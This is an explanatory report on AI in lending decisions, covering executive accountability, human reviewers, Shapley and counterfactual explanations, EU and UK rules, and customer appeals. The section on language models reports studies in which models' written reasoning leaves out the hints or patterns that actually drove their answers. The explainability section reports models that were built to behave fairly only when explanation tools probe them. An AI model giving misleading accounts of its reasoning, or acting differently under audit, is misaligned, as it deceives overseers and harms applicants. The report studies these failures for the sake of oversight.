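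The FCA published a review of AI in retail finance in July, which Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) links to the MPs' criticism. Guidance with examples of good and poor practice followed on 19 October. LawFuel lists governance and accountability as one of the guidance's three main subjects, alongside the treatment of customers and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep its services running). In a November warning about AI agents, the FCA reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

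The FCA issued guidance before the committee's deadline, but it is unclear whether the guidance answered the committee's question. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complains that the October findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects. Examples help a manager whose system resembles one of them, but they are less useful for judging how much understanding is enough. Managers may learn that from enforcement instead. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect the FCA to act on failings it has detected at more than 200 firms.

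### Answering for a system that nobody understands

Buckley and colleagues defend making bank executives answer for AI systems, even though this seems unfair when a system's own developers can't predict what it will do. They argue that responsibility gives executives a strong reason to improve their controls, and that someone can switch the system off if it starts to behave unacceptably. Their example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took offline within a day in 2016 after users provoked it into posting racist messages. Everybody could see what was wrong with Tay, but when a fault adds 190 wrong decisions to the example lender's usual 380, nobody knows there is a reason to switch the system off until the audit finds the fault.

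Executives already answer for things they don't fully understand, such as the advice of tax lawyers or the work of a thousand employees. They manage by asking for evidence and limiting the damage from mistakes. For AI systems, Buckley and colleagues recommend a list of questions by the statistician David Spiegelhalter. The questions include whether the system works in new parts of the real world, whether something simpler would do just as well, and whether the system can signal that it is uncertain. The head of lending could get answers to all three without knowing how a neural network adjusts its weights.

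If the answers are poor, keeping the system out of material decisions may be the reasonable step. A lender that can't find out how a model performs on self-employed applicants can send those applications to employees instead.

Some harm will still be nobody's fault. An executive may test the system, monitor it and react quickly, and a new kind of fault may still harm hundreds of customers. Buckley and colleagues hold that the manager remains responsible for any harm, but also that due diligence is key to the manager's defence. Both can be true only if "responsible" means having to explain the failure and put it right, not necessarily being punished for it. Customers' compensation should not depend on whether an executive was negligent, so the lender should pay it.

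### When the reviewer takes the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a machine's failure. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside, a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the expense of the nearest operator. In a 2019 article, Elish traced this pattern in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The operators took much of the blame in both cases, although confusing instruments and automation had contributed.

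The worst British example comes from the Post Office. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in its branches, in cases that relied on shortfalls reported by its Horizon accounting software. The software was unreliable, and many of the shortfalls it reported were not real.

Naming an executive as responsible for human oversight should make it harder to blame the reviewer for the AI system's errors. It could also have the opposite effect, because the executive may hire reviewers partly to be able to claim a reasonable step was taken, such as having a person check every large loan. A regulator can test for this by asking the executive what share of the system's errors the reviewers catch, since an executive who never tried to find out was using the reviewers as cover.

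A missed error is weak evidence against a reviewer. The example lender's 25 reviewers miss ten errors a day between them, or about two a week each on average. The lender knew this when it designed the process, and if it disciplined reviewers for every miss, it would soon have disciplined the whole team.

Test results for individuals can also mislead. Suppose each reviewer receives 20 planted errors, and the lender plans to warn anyone who catches five or fewer. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 50% has only a 2% chance of scoring that low, but among 25 equally good reviewers, there is about a 41% chance that at least one will. The lender should retest anyone who scores that low before drawing conclusions, and look at the workload and the case files if several people do.

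The EU AI Act puts part of this responsibility on the institution. It requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This duty will apply to credit scoring from December 2027. A lender that then gave its reviewers three minutes per file would struggle to blame them for what they missed.

### Does personal liability deter useful systems?

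An executive who bears the risk of a failure but gets little credit for a success has a reason to avoid new systems. If an upgrade cut the example lender's error rate on small loans from 2% to 1.5%, it would prevent 95 wrong decisions and €28,500 of harm a day. Customers would get much of that benefit, while a failed launch could end the head of lending's career. Buckley and colleagues warn that good managers may stay away from AI and leave it to less thoughtful ones.

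The British evidence suggests that any such effect is limited. About 95% of the firms that the PRA surveyed for a 2020 evaluation said the regime had improved individual behaviour, though some may have answered favourably because their regulator was asking. The regime also hasn't prevented most firms from adopting AI. Few of them let agents act with little human involvement, which might reflect fear of liability or ordinary prudence. In 2025 the government proposed to halve the regime's administrative burden, but this would not change who is accountable for a failure.

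Deterrence can also be too weak. Westpac, an Australian bank, agreed in 2020 to pay A$1.3 billion for more than 23 million breaches of anti-money-laundering law, many caused by a fault in software for international payments. Buckley and colleagues cite the case to warn how much damage an innocuous-looking program can do. They would combine individual responsibility with some duties that the whole leadership shares, because managers who answer only for their own areas may stop watching the areas their colleagues run.

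Regulators could reduce the bias against new systems by treating keeping an old one as a decision for which someone is accountable. If the head of lending rejects the upgrade, the responsibility table should list who is accountable for the 95 extra errors a day.

### When the supplier holds the knowledge

Outside suppliers often don't share a system's training data, design or test results. A response from the industry body TheCityUK, *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, asks for clarity on how the senior manager rules apply when the supply chain includes unregulated technology companies. The FCA's October guidance warns firms of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*).

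Abarca's case suggests that an executive can't pass the responsibility on. The executive is usually the only person who can refuse to buy a system. Buckley and colleagues report that senior people at some major Australian banks accepted assurances from AI developers that they would never have accepted from other suppliers, apparently because the technology intimidated them.

The example lender's contract could require the supplier to report results for each group of applicants, give notice before changing the model, provide access to the logs, and let the lender run its own tests. The lender could then test the model, without access to the supplier's code, on 3,000 old applications for which it knows the right answer. A large bank can insist on terms like these, but a small one may have to accept what a dominant supplier offers. Its executive can then do little except restrict the model to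 less important decisions or choose another model.

Regulators can help by dealing directly with the largest suppliers. British rules in force since 2025 let regulators oversee "critical third parties", companies whose failure could threaten the financial system, but only after the Treasury has designated them. The Treasury Committee wanted the major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of 2026. In April, Breeden wrote that the Treasury was still gathering evidence and had designated none. Breeden also mentions an industry taskforce's "shared responsibility model", which divides the management of security risks between AI providers and financial firms.

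Even designation would not fully protect the example lender's customers. The regime covers failures and disruptions large enough to threaten confidence in the financial system. A credit model that runs without interruption but wrongly refuses 380 people a day would not trigger it, so the head of lending would still have to find those errors.

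## What explanations do for reviewers and for system-wide supervision

A reviewer at the example lender has 12 minutes for a large loan, including perhaps 30 seconds to find out why the software refused it. The reviewer needs a case explanation, which gives the reasons for one decision, because a chart of the whole model won't show that an applicant's salary was entered with a zero missing. A validator has weeks to judge whether the software is fit to decide thousands of loans. This requires a model explanation, which describes how the system behaves across all cases, since the reasons for one refusal won't show that the software treats self-employed people badly.

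Specialists call the two kinds "local" and "global" explainability. *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), treats global explainability as a concern of developers, validators and regulators. It links local explainability to customers, who often have a legal right to reasons. Reviewers also need local explanations, mostly to tell quickly which figure in the file to check.

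### A refusal with a points-based score

Suppose someone applies for a €20,000 loan. The lender uses a scorecard, the traditional method, which gives points for each input and adds them up. The pass mark is 400.

| Input | Applicant's points | Most possible | Average approved applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90 | 180 | 110 |
| Existing debts | 80 | 130 | 115 |
| Missed payments (one) | 120 | 180 | 175 |
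| Time in current job | 70 | 100 | 80 |
| Total | 360 | 590 | 480 |

The applicant is 40 points short. Full points for time in the job would add only 30, so a mistake there could not have changed the result, and the reviewer doesn't need to check it. A clean payment record would add 60, so if the credit bureau has attached another person's missed payment to the file, the correct score is 420 and the lender should approve the loan. The reviewer can do this sum by hand because the points are the model itself, not a later description of it.

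But the table doesn't show whether the inputs are true or which reason is the main one. Measured against the maximum score, the applicant loses the most points on income (90). Measured against the average approved applicant, they lose the most on the missed payment (55), and income comes third (20). Both rankings are correct, but a reviewer who sees only the first may call the employer to check the income when the error is in the credit bureau's record of the missed payment.

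A simple scorecard also treats each input separately. It takes off the same number of points for high debt whether or not the applicant has missed a payment, although the combination may be much riskier than either alone.

### The same refusal with Shapley values

A machine-learning model can take such combinations into account, but it has no points to read off. Lenders often explain its output with Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the gap between the applicant's predicted chance of default and the average prediction for a comparison group.

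Suppose the model gives the same applicant an 8% chance of default, above the lender's 5% cut-off, while the comparison group averages 2%. For simplicity, suppose also that the applicant differs from the group only in the debts and the missed payment.

| What the model knows about the applicant | Predicted chance of default |
|---|---|
| Neither fact | 2% |
| Debts only | 3% |
| Missed payment only | 4% |
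| Both facts | 8% |

If the debts come first, they add 1 percentage point and the missed payment then adds 5. In the other order, the missed payment adds 2 and the debts add 4. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, which is 2.5 points for the debts and 3.5 for the missed payment. Together they make up the whole 6-point gap.

With *n* inputs, the value of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

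The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and *v* is the model's prediction from only the inputs in that set. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. The credit model in Tiwari's prototype has 18 inputs, which form 262,144 sets, so programs such as SHAP, the usual tool, use shortcuts or approximations.

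A reviewer gets a ranked list within seconds but can easily misread it. Suppose the bureau has overstated the debts and the real ones are ordinary. A reviewer who subtracts the debts' 2.5 points from the predicted 8% gets 5.5%, which is still above the cut-off, and confirms the refusal. The table shows that the model would give about 4%, which is low enough for approval. Shapley values divide up a prediction the model has already made and don't show what it would predict from different facts. The case file should therefore let the reviewer correct a figure and run the model again.

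A counterfactual explanation comes closer to that, because it gives the smallest change to the inputs that would change the result. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example "your mortgage would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower", which they consider more suitable for laypeople than a technical explanation. A reviewer can use it too, by checking whether a recent bank statement shows lower debts. Usually many such changes are possible, so the program needs a rule for choosing between them, which means comparing, for example, €1,000 of debt with a month of employment.

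### When inputs overlap or explanations shift

Suppose the lender adds a second input, monthly repayments, that carries the same information as total debts. The prediction is still 8%. The three inputs can now be added in six orders, and in each one the second debt input adds nothing because the first already supplied the same information. The missed payment's value rises from 3.5 to 4 points, and each debt input gets only 1. Debt now looks like a minor reason for the refusal, although nothing about the applicant or the decision has changed. The lender can avoid some of this distortion by grouping related inputs before showing them to a reviewer.

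That calculation fills in withheld inputs with values from applicants who resemble this one. It can therefore attribute influence to an input the model never uses, such as nationality, because that input correlates with a short credit history. Many programs instead draw the values at random from all applicants. An unused input then gets zero, but the program runs the model on improbable applicants, such as someone who earns €900 a month and repays €2,000. A zero for nationality can also hide that the length of the credit history is acting as a proxy for it.

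Explanations can also be unstable. LIME, another common tool, makes slightly altered copies of an application, runs them through the model and fits a simpler model to the results. It generates the copies at random, so two runs on the same application may give different reasons. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also cite research in which small changes to the data led to drastically different explanations, and note that there is no accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct.

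Tiwari reports much better stability for the credit prototype, where the rankings of the inputs in 2017 and 2018 had a correlation of 0.9959. With 18 inputs, that means only two pairs of neighbours swapped places. However, both rankings come from the same trained model and average over tens of thousands of loans. They reassure a validator, but they are little evidence of whether one applicant's reasons would stay the same after a small correction to the file.

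### What validators learn from a model explanation

A validator can average the size of the Shapley values over many applicants to see which inputs matter most. A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one input varies. If the predicted risk fell as missed payments rose, the validator would suspect a fault in the data.

Averages can mislead here too. If more time in the job lowers the predicted risk by 2 points for half the applicants and raises it by 2 points for the rest, the averaged plot is flat and the input looks irrelevant. Plotting a line for each applicant shows the split.

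These tools also need skilled users. In a 2020 study led by Harmanpreet Kaur, which included a survey of 197 data scientists, participants trusted interpretability tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The same year, Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated against real people, but LIME and SHAP failed to reveal it. The models detected the artificial cases that such tools generate and produced unbiased results for them. A lender that buys a model should also test its decisions on real applications, because the supplier's charts could be wrong or rigged.

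Regulators have the same problem. According to the Financial Stability Board's draft, the BIS is working with authorities in Hong Kong, Britain and Saudi Arabia on Project Noor, a prototype that would let regulators use their own explanation tools to examine banks' models.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

The best-known experiments are discouraging. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked a total of 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same estimates from the model, but only some could see how it calculated them. People who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting what it would do but worse at noticing its large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

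In another 2021 study, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people judged product reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The 2024 meta-analysis of people working with AI found no significant benefit from adding explanations.

Explanations that only make reviewers agree with the AI more often can help an overconfident team, though they harm a careful one. Suppose explanations cut the share of errors that the example lender's reviewers correct from 50% to 40%, and also halve the share of right decisions that they overturn. For the usual team, which overturns 0.2% of right decisions without explanations, the gain per large loan falls from €40 to €34. For a team that overturns 1%, a loss of €6.80 becomes a gain of €10.60.

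In five studies by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations did reduce the acceptance of wrong answers when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze. The worked refusal fits this finding. A reviewer can check "Missed payment, 3 March, Bank X" with one phone call, whereas a bar chart of 18 inputs gives the reviewer more to read and no specific fact to check.

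Making people think before they accept an AI's advice also helps. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared ordinary explanations with designs that did this, for instance by asking for a person's own answer before showing the AI's. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, but people liked the most effective ones least. A lender that chooses its screens based on reviewers' preferences may well pick a less effective design.

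Evidence from finance is thinner. Murat Dikmen and Catherine Burns (2022) had non-experts invest in a simulated lending market with an AI assistant. Participants who also had access to experts' knowledge about lending relied less on the assistant when it was wrong, but their investments did no better overall. In a French study of online life-insurance advice, Astrid Bertrand and colleagues (2023) found that listing the customer characteristics behind a recommendation did not improve people's understanding or their ability to tell good advice from bad. Dialogue-based explanations raised trust, sometimes to the user's detriment.

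The most relevant recent result is a 2025 field experiment by Wang, Zhang and Lu, in which professional loan evaluators improved decisions in the few cases where the software's reasons contradicted one another. This suggests that a case explanation can be most useful when it looks wrong. Tiwari's 2026 prototype shows a reviewer Shapley values, but its evaluation tests whether the explanation is present and valid, not whether it improves the reviewer's decisions.

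A lender could test this on its own staff by planting errors in files and showing the explanation in half of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 60%, the example lender would need about 385 planted errors with the explanation and 385 without it. At one planted error a day for each of its 25 reviewers, the test would take about 31 working days.

### The reasons a language model gives

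Some lenders now use large language models to read files and draft credit memos. These models can write a fluent case explanation for any recommendation, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that the stated reasons don't necessarily reflect how the model reached its conclusion.

This happens because a language model produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, based on patterns learned from human writing. When someone asks it why it recommended a refusal, it writes the kind of reason people give for refusals, which need not match the calculation behind the recommendation. In 2025, Anthropic, an AI company, traced part of how one of its models calculates. To add 36 and 59, the model combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

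Reasoning that a model writes out before its answer can influence the answer, but it may still leave out a decisive factor. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always "A". The models then tended to choose "A" on new questions, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. In another test, where the question itself suggested a wrong answer, one model's accuracy fell by about 36 percentage points, and again the reasoning almost never mentioned the suggestion. Anthropic later added hints to questions. In cases where the models used a hint, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025. Newer ones may mention such influences more often, but a lender can't assume that they do.

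A memo might give "high debts relative to income" as the reason for a refusal that really depended on the applicant's name. A validator can test for this by changing only the name in a few hundred files and running each version several times, because the model's output can vary even for the same file. If the recommendations change systematically, the name affects them, regardless of the reasons in the memos.

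The written reasons are still useful to a reviewer, who can check each factual claim against the documents and catch errors, such as a memo that mentions two missed payments when the file contains none. They may also help developers. At a February 2026 meeting of the Bank of England's AI Consortium, one member suggested that tracking a language model's reasoning could help to assess how decisions have evolved while a firm develops a system. Developers can compare thousands of reasoning traces and test what they find, which a reviewer with one file can't do.

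### What regulators ask for

Regulators don't agree on what explainability means. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a definition from US agencies about how a system uses inputs to produce outputs, and one from the OECD about whether the people affected can understand the outcome. A scorecard can satisfy both definitions, but a neural network with a simple counterfactual explanation might satisfy only the OECD's.

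The BIS paper proposes that explainability requirements rise with the risk of the use. It points out that existing rules, ironically, make explainability matter most for the models that lack it, because opacity contributes to a high-risk rating. Under its proposal, institutions could use a model that falls somewhat short of the standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models and they adopt safeguards, such as repeated stability tests, human oversight and automatic circuit breakers. The paper suggests tighter limits for models used to set a bank's minimum capital, since an error there could weaken the whole bank.

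The Financial Stability Board's June draft sets out a similar sequence of choices. Institutions may pick a more explainable model where it performs about as well. Otherwise, they apply explanation methods, preferably two or more together, and add compensating controls such as stress tests, comparison with another model, narrower permitted uses and more human oversight. If the remaining risk is too high, they consider a more explainable system even if it performs worse. The Board accepts less explainable AI for some fraud detection but says credit decisions may warrant more explainability. According to Turner, the final report of October 2026 still favours explainable models where appropriate, with extra controls where transparency is limited.

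Using two explanation methods offers less protection when both have the same weakness. LIME and the common versions of SHAP both run the model on altered applicant data, so overlapping inputs can distort both explanations. Agreement between them is then little evidence that either is correct.

The Cyber Risk Institute, a coalition of financial firms and trade associations, told the Board that institutions may be unable to show exactly how an advanced model reaches a decision. It wants institutions to meet transparency goals mainly through governance, testing, monitoring and documentation. That is reasonable for system-wide supervision, which relies on tests anyway, but a reviewer cannot learn from any of these measures which figure to check.

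The Bank of England's consortium has moved in the same direction for generative AI. In June 2026, a working group presented an outcomes-based definition that focuses on understanding decision-making and on whether systems behave as intended, according to the Bank's minutes. The group's case study met the definition through a human in the loop, tests with hostile inputs and auditable records of decisions. These are members' views, not the Bank's policy.

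An outcomes-based definition of explainability has the advantage that firms can test it. Its weakness is that it relies on a human in the loop. If reviewers need an explanation to do their job, their presence can't also be what makes the system explainable. A member's suggestion of separate approaches for firms that develop models and firms that only deploy them is more promising, because firms that only deploy models often can't inspect them.

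### Can stronger review make up for a system nobody can explain?

There is a good case that human review can work without explanations. A reviewer can compare a decision with the facts without knowing how the software reached it, much as a second doctor can examine a patient without asking how the first reached a diagnosis. The Chinese loan officers added value through what they learned in meetings with applicants, which no explanation of the software would have included. International guidance for insurance regulators, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise, also lists human oversight among the measures to consider when a highly complex system can't be made as explainable as desired.

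The first objection is that reviewers have little time. Without a case explanation, a reviewer has to check all 18 inputs in 12 minutes, or 40 seconds each. With the scorecard, the reviewer had only three inputs to check and four minutes for each. Without an explanation, the reviewer also can't tell whether an odd-looking decision is a mistake or an insight. Suppose 18 of the day's 20 wrong decisions on large loans look odd to reviewers, but so do 49 of the 980 right ones. Then 73% of the odd-looking decisions are right, and a reviewer with no further evidence should leave them alone.

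Some regulators are stricter. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates says a firm must not consider an outside supplier's model fit for purpose unless it fully understands the model, regardless of how much review the model gets. Read literally, this would rule out nearly every large language model. Japan's guidelines, by contrast, acknowledge that a firm may have to validate a supplier's model on the best information available.

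The right answer depends on which explanation is missing. If the lender lacks only case explanations, reviewers with time and outside facts can often make up for the lack. They can't replace a model explanation, because reading files one at a time won't show that the software penalises a whole group. Tests across many applicants can fill part of that gap. The Board's example of increased human oversight, heightened scrutiny of outputs after deployment, could mean such tests.

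This also affects how much accuracy a lender should give up for an explainable model. Suppose a scorecard gets 2.4% of decisions wrong instead of 2%. On large loans, that means 24 errors a day instead of 20. If clearer reasons raised the reviewers' catch rate from 50% to 60%, about 10 errors a day would remain in either case, though the experiments give little reason to expect such a rise. Nobody reviews small loans, so clearer reasons would not help catch the 76 wrong decisions the scorecard would add there each day, which would cause €22,800 of harm.

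## How customers' appeals correct decisions

Nobody at the example lender reads a small-loan application before the answer goes out, so an applicant whom the software wrongly refuses can reach a person only by appealing. Appeals have an advantage over review and audits because applicants know what they earn and whether they missed a payment, while an employee has to look it up. But customers appeal only if they suspect a mistake and think it worth contesting, and most don't appeal.

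### From the refusal to an outside complaint

Suppose an applicant who earns €1,800 a month asks to borrow €600 to pay the rent. The software misreads the salary as €180 and refuses the loan.

The lender first has to tell the customer that it has refused the loan, that software made the decision, and how to appeal. Some customers never get a useful notice. If a mistake leads the software to raise someone's interest rate rather than refuse the loan, that person receives an offer and will probably assume the rate is normal. When a bank suspects money laundering, the law may forbid it from telling the customer why it blocked a payment, because the explanation could warn a criminal.

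The notice also needs to give reasons specific enough for the applicant to spot an error quickly. If the lender recorded a monthly income of €1,800 as €180, the notice should state the €180 figure. An applicant told only "insufficient income" may well believe that the lender requires more than €1,800.

The applicant then sends evidence. A payslip is enough in this case, and the lender shouldn't demand a new one if it already has the original. A credit bureau's mistake takes longer to fix because the bureau has to correct its own record, but the lender could accept a bank statement in the meantime.

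Next, a reviewer corrects the salary, runs the application again and approves the loan if the result changes. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Sometimes the figures are right, but the applicant raises something the model can't take into account, such as a gap in income during parental leave. A reviewer who can't override the score will have to reject that appeal, even if it is a good one.

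The lender's reply to an appeal should address the point the applicant made, since a standard letter restating the refusal doesn't show whether anyone read their evidence, such as a payslip. An applicant who is still dissatisfied can go to court, or complain to a data protection authority or an ombudsman, who settles disputes out of court. Ombudsmen mostly look at whether the lender treated the applicant fairly, and are reluctant to tell it whom to lend to.

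### What makes the second look independent

If the lender runs the same software on the same file, it will get the same answer, so an appeal can change the decision only if the lender considers new facts or judges the file differently.

On large loans, having a different person decide the appeal may not be enough of a safeguard. The example lender's reviewers have already corrected ten of the 20 daily errors on these loans, so appeals can correct only the ten they missed. As with a second approval, the colleague who decides the appeal needs different evidence from the first reviewer. The applicant's letter may provide it, and the colleague should read it before seeing the score and the first reviewer's conclusion.

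The person who decides appeals shouldn't report to the manager who runs the loan software, because each successful appeal makes the software look worse. The lender also shouldn't reward staff for closing appeals quickly, because rejecting an appeal takes less work than investigating it.

Results from outside bodies suggest that firms often fail to correct their own mistakes. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which takes a complaint only after the firm has had a chance to resolve it, found for the customer in more than a third of the cases it resolved in the year to March 2024. Those cases cover every kind of financial product, and few are about automated refusals. People with strong cases are also more likely to persist, so the share is weak evidence about the complaints that ended at the firm.

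### Article 22 and the credit-score rulings

The main European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions are when the automated decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where a lender relies on contract or consent, the customer can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The GDPR protects individuals, so a company that is refused a loan can't use it.

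Lenders were long able to avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. The credit bureau calculated the score and said it decided nothing, while the bank had an employee sign the refusal and said software hadn't decided alone. The Court of Justice of the EU closed much of this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that the applicant would otherwise have no effective protection, since the bank usually can't explain a score the bureau produced.

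The ruling does not specify how much reliance on a score is too much. A lender can't settle this by reporting how often staff override scores, so it would do better to show what its reviewers examine and how many errors planted to test them they catch.

The second ruling, from February 2025, concerned a mobile phone operator that refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet would not fully explain the assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation, in a form they could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. It suggested that telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the outcome might be enough, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. Providing only a formula would not be enough. A company that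 claims a trade secret must give the protected information to the authority or court, which then weighs the secret against the customer's rights.

Through such a request, the applicant with the misread salary could learn that an income of €1,800 would have led to approval. But a company generally has a month to answer, and the applicant's rent may be due within days.

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to amend Article 22 through a second Digital Omnibus, separate from the one that postponed parts of the AI Act. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, have resisted too. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a Council draft that appeared to drop the restructuring of the article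 (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), likewise describes a compromise that keeps the ban and its limited exceptions.

The drafts would still make the contract exception easier to use. Under a May text from the Council of the EU (2026), a lender could let software decide alone even if a person could have made the decision. This would help the example lender, which might otherwise have to explain why automation is "necessary" when it could hire 475 more reviewers. If several automated methods worked equally well, a lender should choose the least intrusive.

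None of this is law yet, so Article 22 is unchanged. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has a position, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that Parliament still had none four days after the announcement.

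### The new right to a review of credit decisions

The European Union's new Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), gives borrowers a stronger right from 20 November 2026. When a lender uses automated processing to assess whether a consumer can repay, the consumer can demand a clear explanation, express their own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant without delay. If it used automated processing, it must also tell them about their right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision.

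Unlike Article 22, this duty applies even if the assessment only *involves* automated processing. So a lender can't escape it by adding an employee who signs whatever the software proposes, and nobody has to argue about how strongly the lender relied on the score.

Under other provisions in the text that the Council of the EU published, a lender that refuses an applicant because of an entry in a credit database must tell them the search result, which database it used and what categories of data it considered. There must also be a complaint procedure for challenging the database's contents. An applicant whose record contains someone else's missed payment needs the search result to find the error and the complaint procedure to challenge it.

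However, Article 18 of the directive doesn't set a deadline for the review or require a different person to carry it out. It also doesn't cover mortgages, which fall under a weaker rule in the older Mortgage Credit Directive. Under the chapter *Creditworthiness Assessment*, the lender has to tell a refused applicant when the decision was based on automated processing, but the applicant has no equivalent right to a review.

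Because a directive takes effect through national laws, protection also depends on where the borrower lives. Germany's new rules cover small loans and "buy now, pay later" purchases, according to *Neues Kreditrecht ab 20. November 2026* by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW. In October, the Commission gave Spain two months to adapt its rules, according to Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026).

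Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people seriously affected by a decision that an institution based on the output of a high-risk system. The institution must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't have to reconsider the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right, so it should matter less for consumer loans than for life and health insurance. It is unclear when customers can first rely on Article 86, because it is outside the chapter postponed to December 2027 but depends on that chapter's definition of high-risk systems.

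### Britain and the United States

Britain has moved away from the European default. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection changes took effect in February 2026, institutions may generally let software make significant decisions alone if they provide safeguards. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The safeguards resemble those in Article 22: information about the decision, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the result. They apply when a decision involved no "meaningful human involvement", so British lenders may still argue over whether a hurried review counts as meaningful.

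The British reform would change little for the example lender's applicants after a refusal. It mainly frees the lender from having to fit its software into one of three exceptions beforehand, so the quality of the appeal matters more.

American law concentrates on the reasons for a refusal. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. A refused applicant is entitled to the specific main reasons, and the lender can't simply say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or the required score. The regulation's official commentary suggests picking the reasons from a scorecard by finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. For the refused €20,000 application, this method would put the missed payment first.

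In circulars published in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse a creditor from giving specific reasons. An agency can easily withdraw such guidance, and the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. But the duty to give specific reasons doesn't depend on the circulars, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B.

If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles the applicant to a free copy and lets them dispute errors, which the bureau usually has to investigate within 30 days. No general federal rule then requires the lender to have a person reconsider the application, but many card companies do so if the applicant calls.

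| Rule | When it applies | What the customer can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Software alone makes a decision with serious effects | Human intervention and a way to contest the decision |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Automated processing plays a part in a credit assessment | Explanation and review |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A high-risk system's output leads to a decision with serious effects | Explanation |
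| UK reform of 2025 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information, human intervention and a way to contest the decision |
| US Regulation B | A lender refuses credit | Specific reasons |

### How few errors appeals correct

Suppose half of the example lender's 380 daily errors on small loans are wrong refusals, 5% of those applicants appeal, and 60% of them succeed:

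190 × 5% × 60% ≈ 6

Through appeals, the lender corrects about six of its 190 wrong refusals a day, or 3%. Better appeal reviewers would hardly help, because even if every appeal against a wrong refusal succeeded, the lender would correct only nine or ten a day. Real-time review at the lender's usual standard would have corrected half of the 190. For appeals to match that, about 83% of wrongly refused applicants would have to appeal.

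The other 190 errors are loans that the lender should not have granted, and borrowers don't appeal against approvals. Some complain later, when they can't repay. In the year to March 2019, the British ombudsman received nearly 40,000 complaints about payday loans, more than twice as many as the year before. Many came from borrowers who said that the lender should never have approved their loans. By then they had often paid a great deal in interest.

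Under Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive, a European lender may not cancel a loan or worsen its terms because it assessed the borrower incorrectly, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information. This is fair to borrowers, who may already have spent the money, but it means the lender has to catch such errors before it signs.

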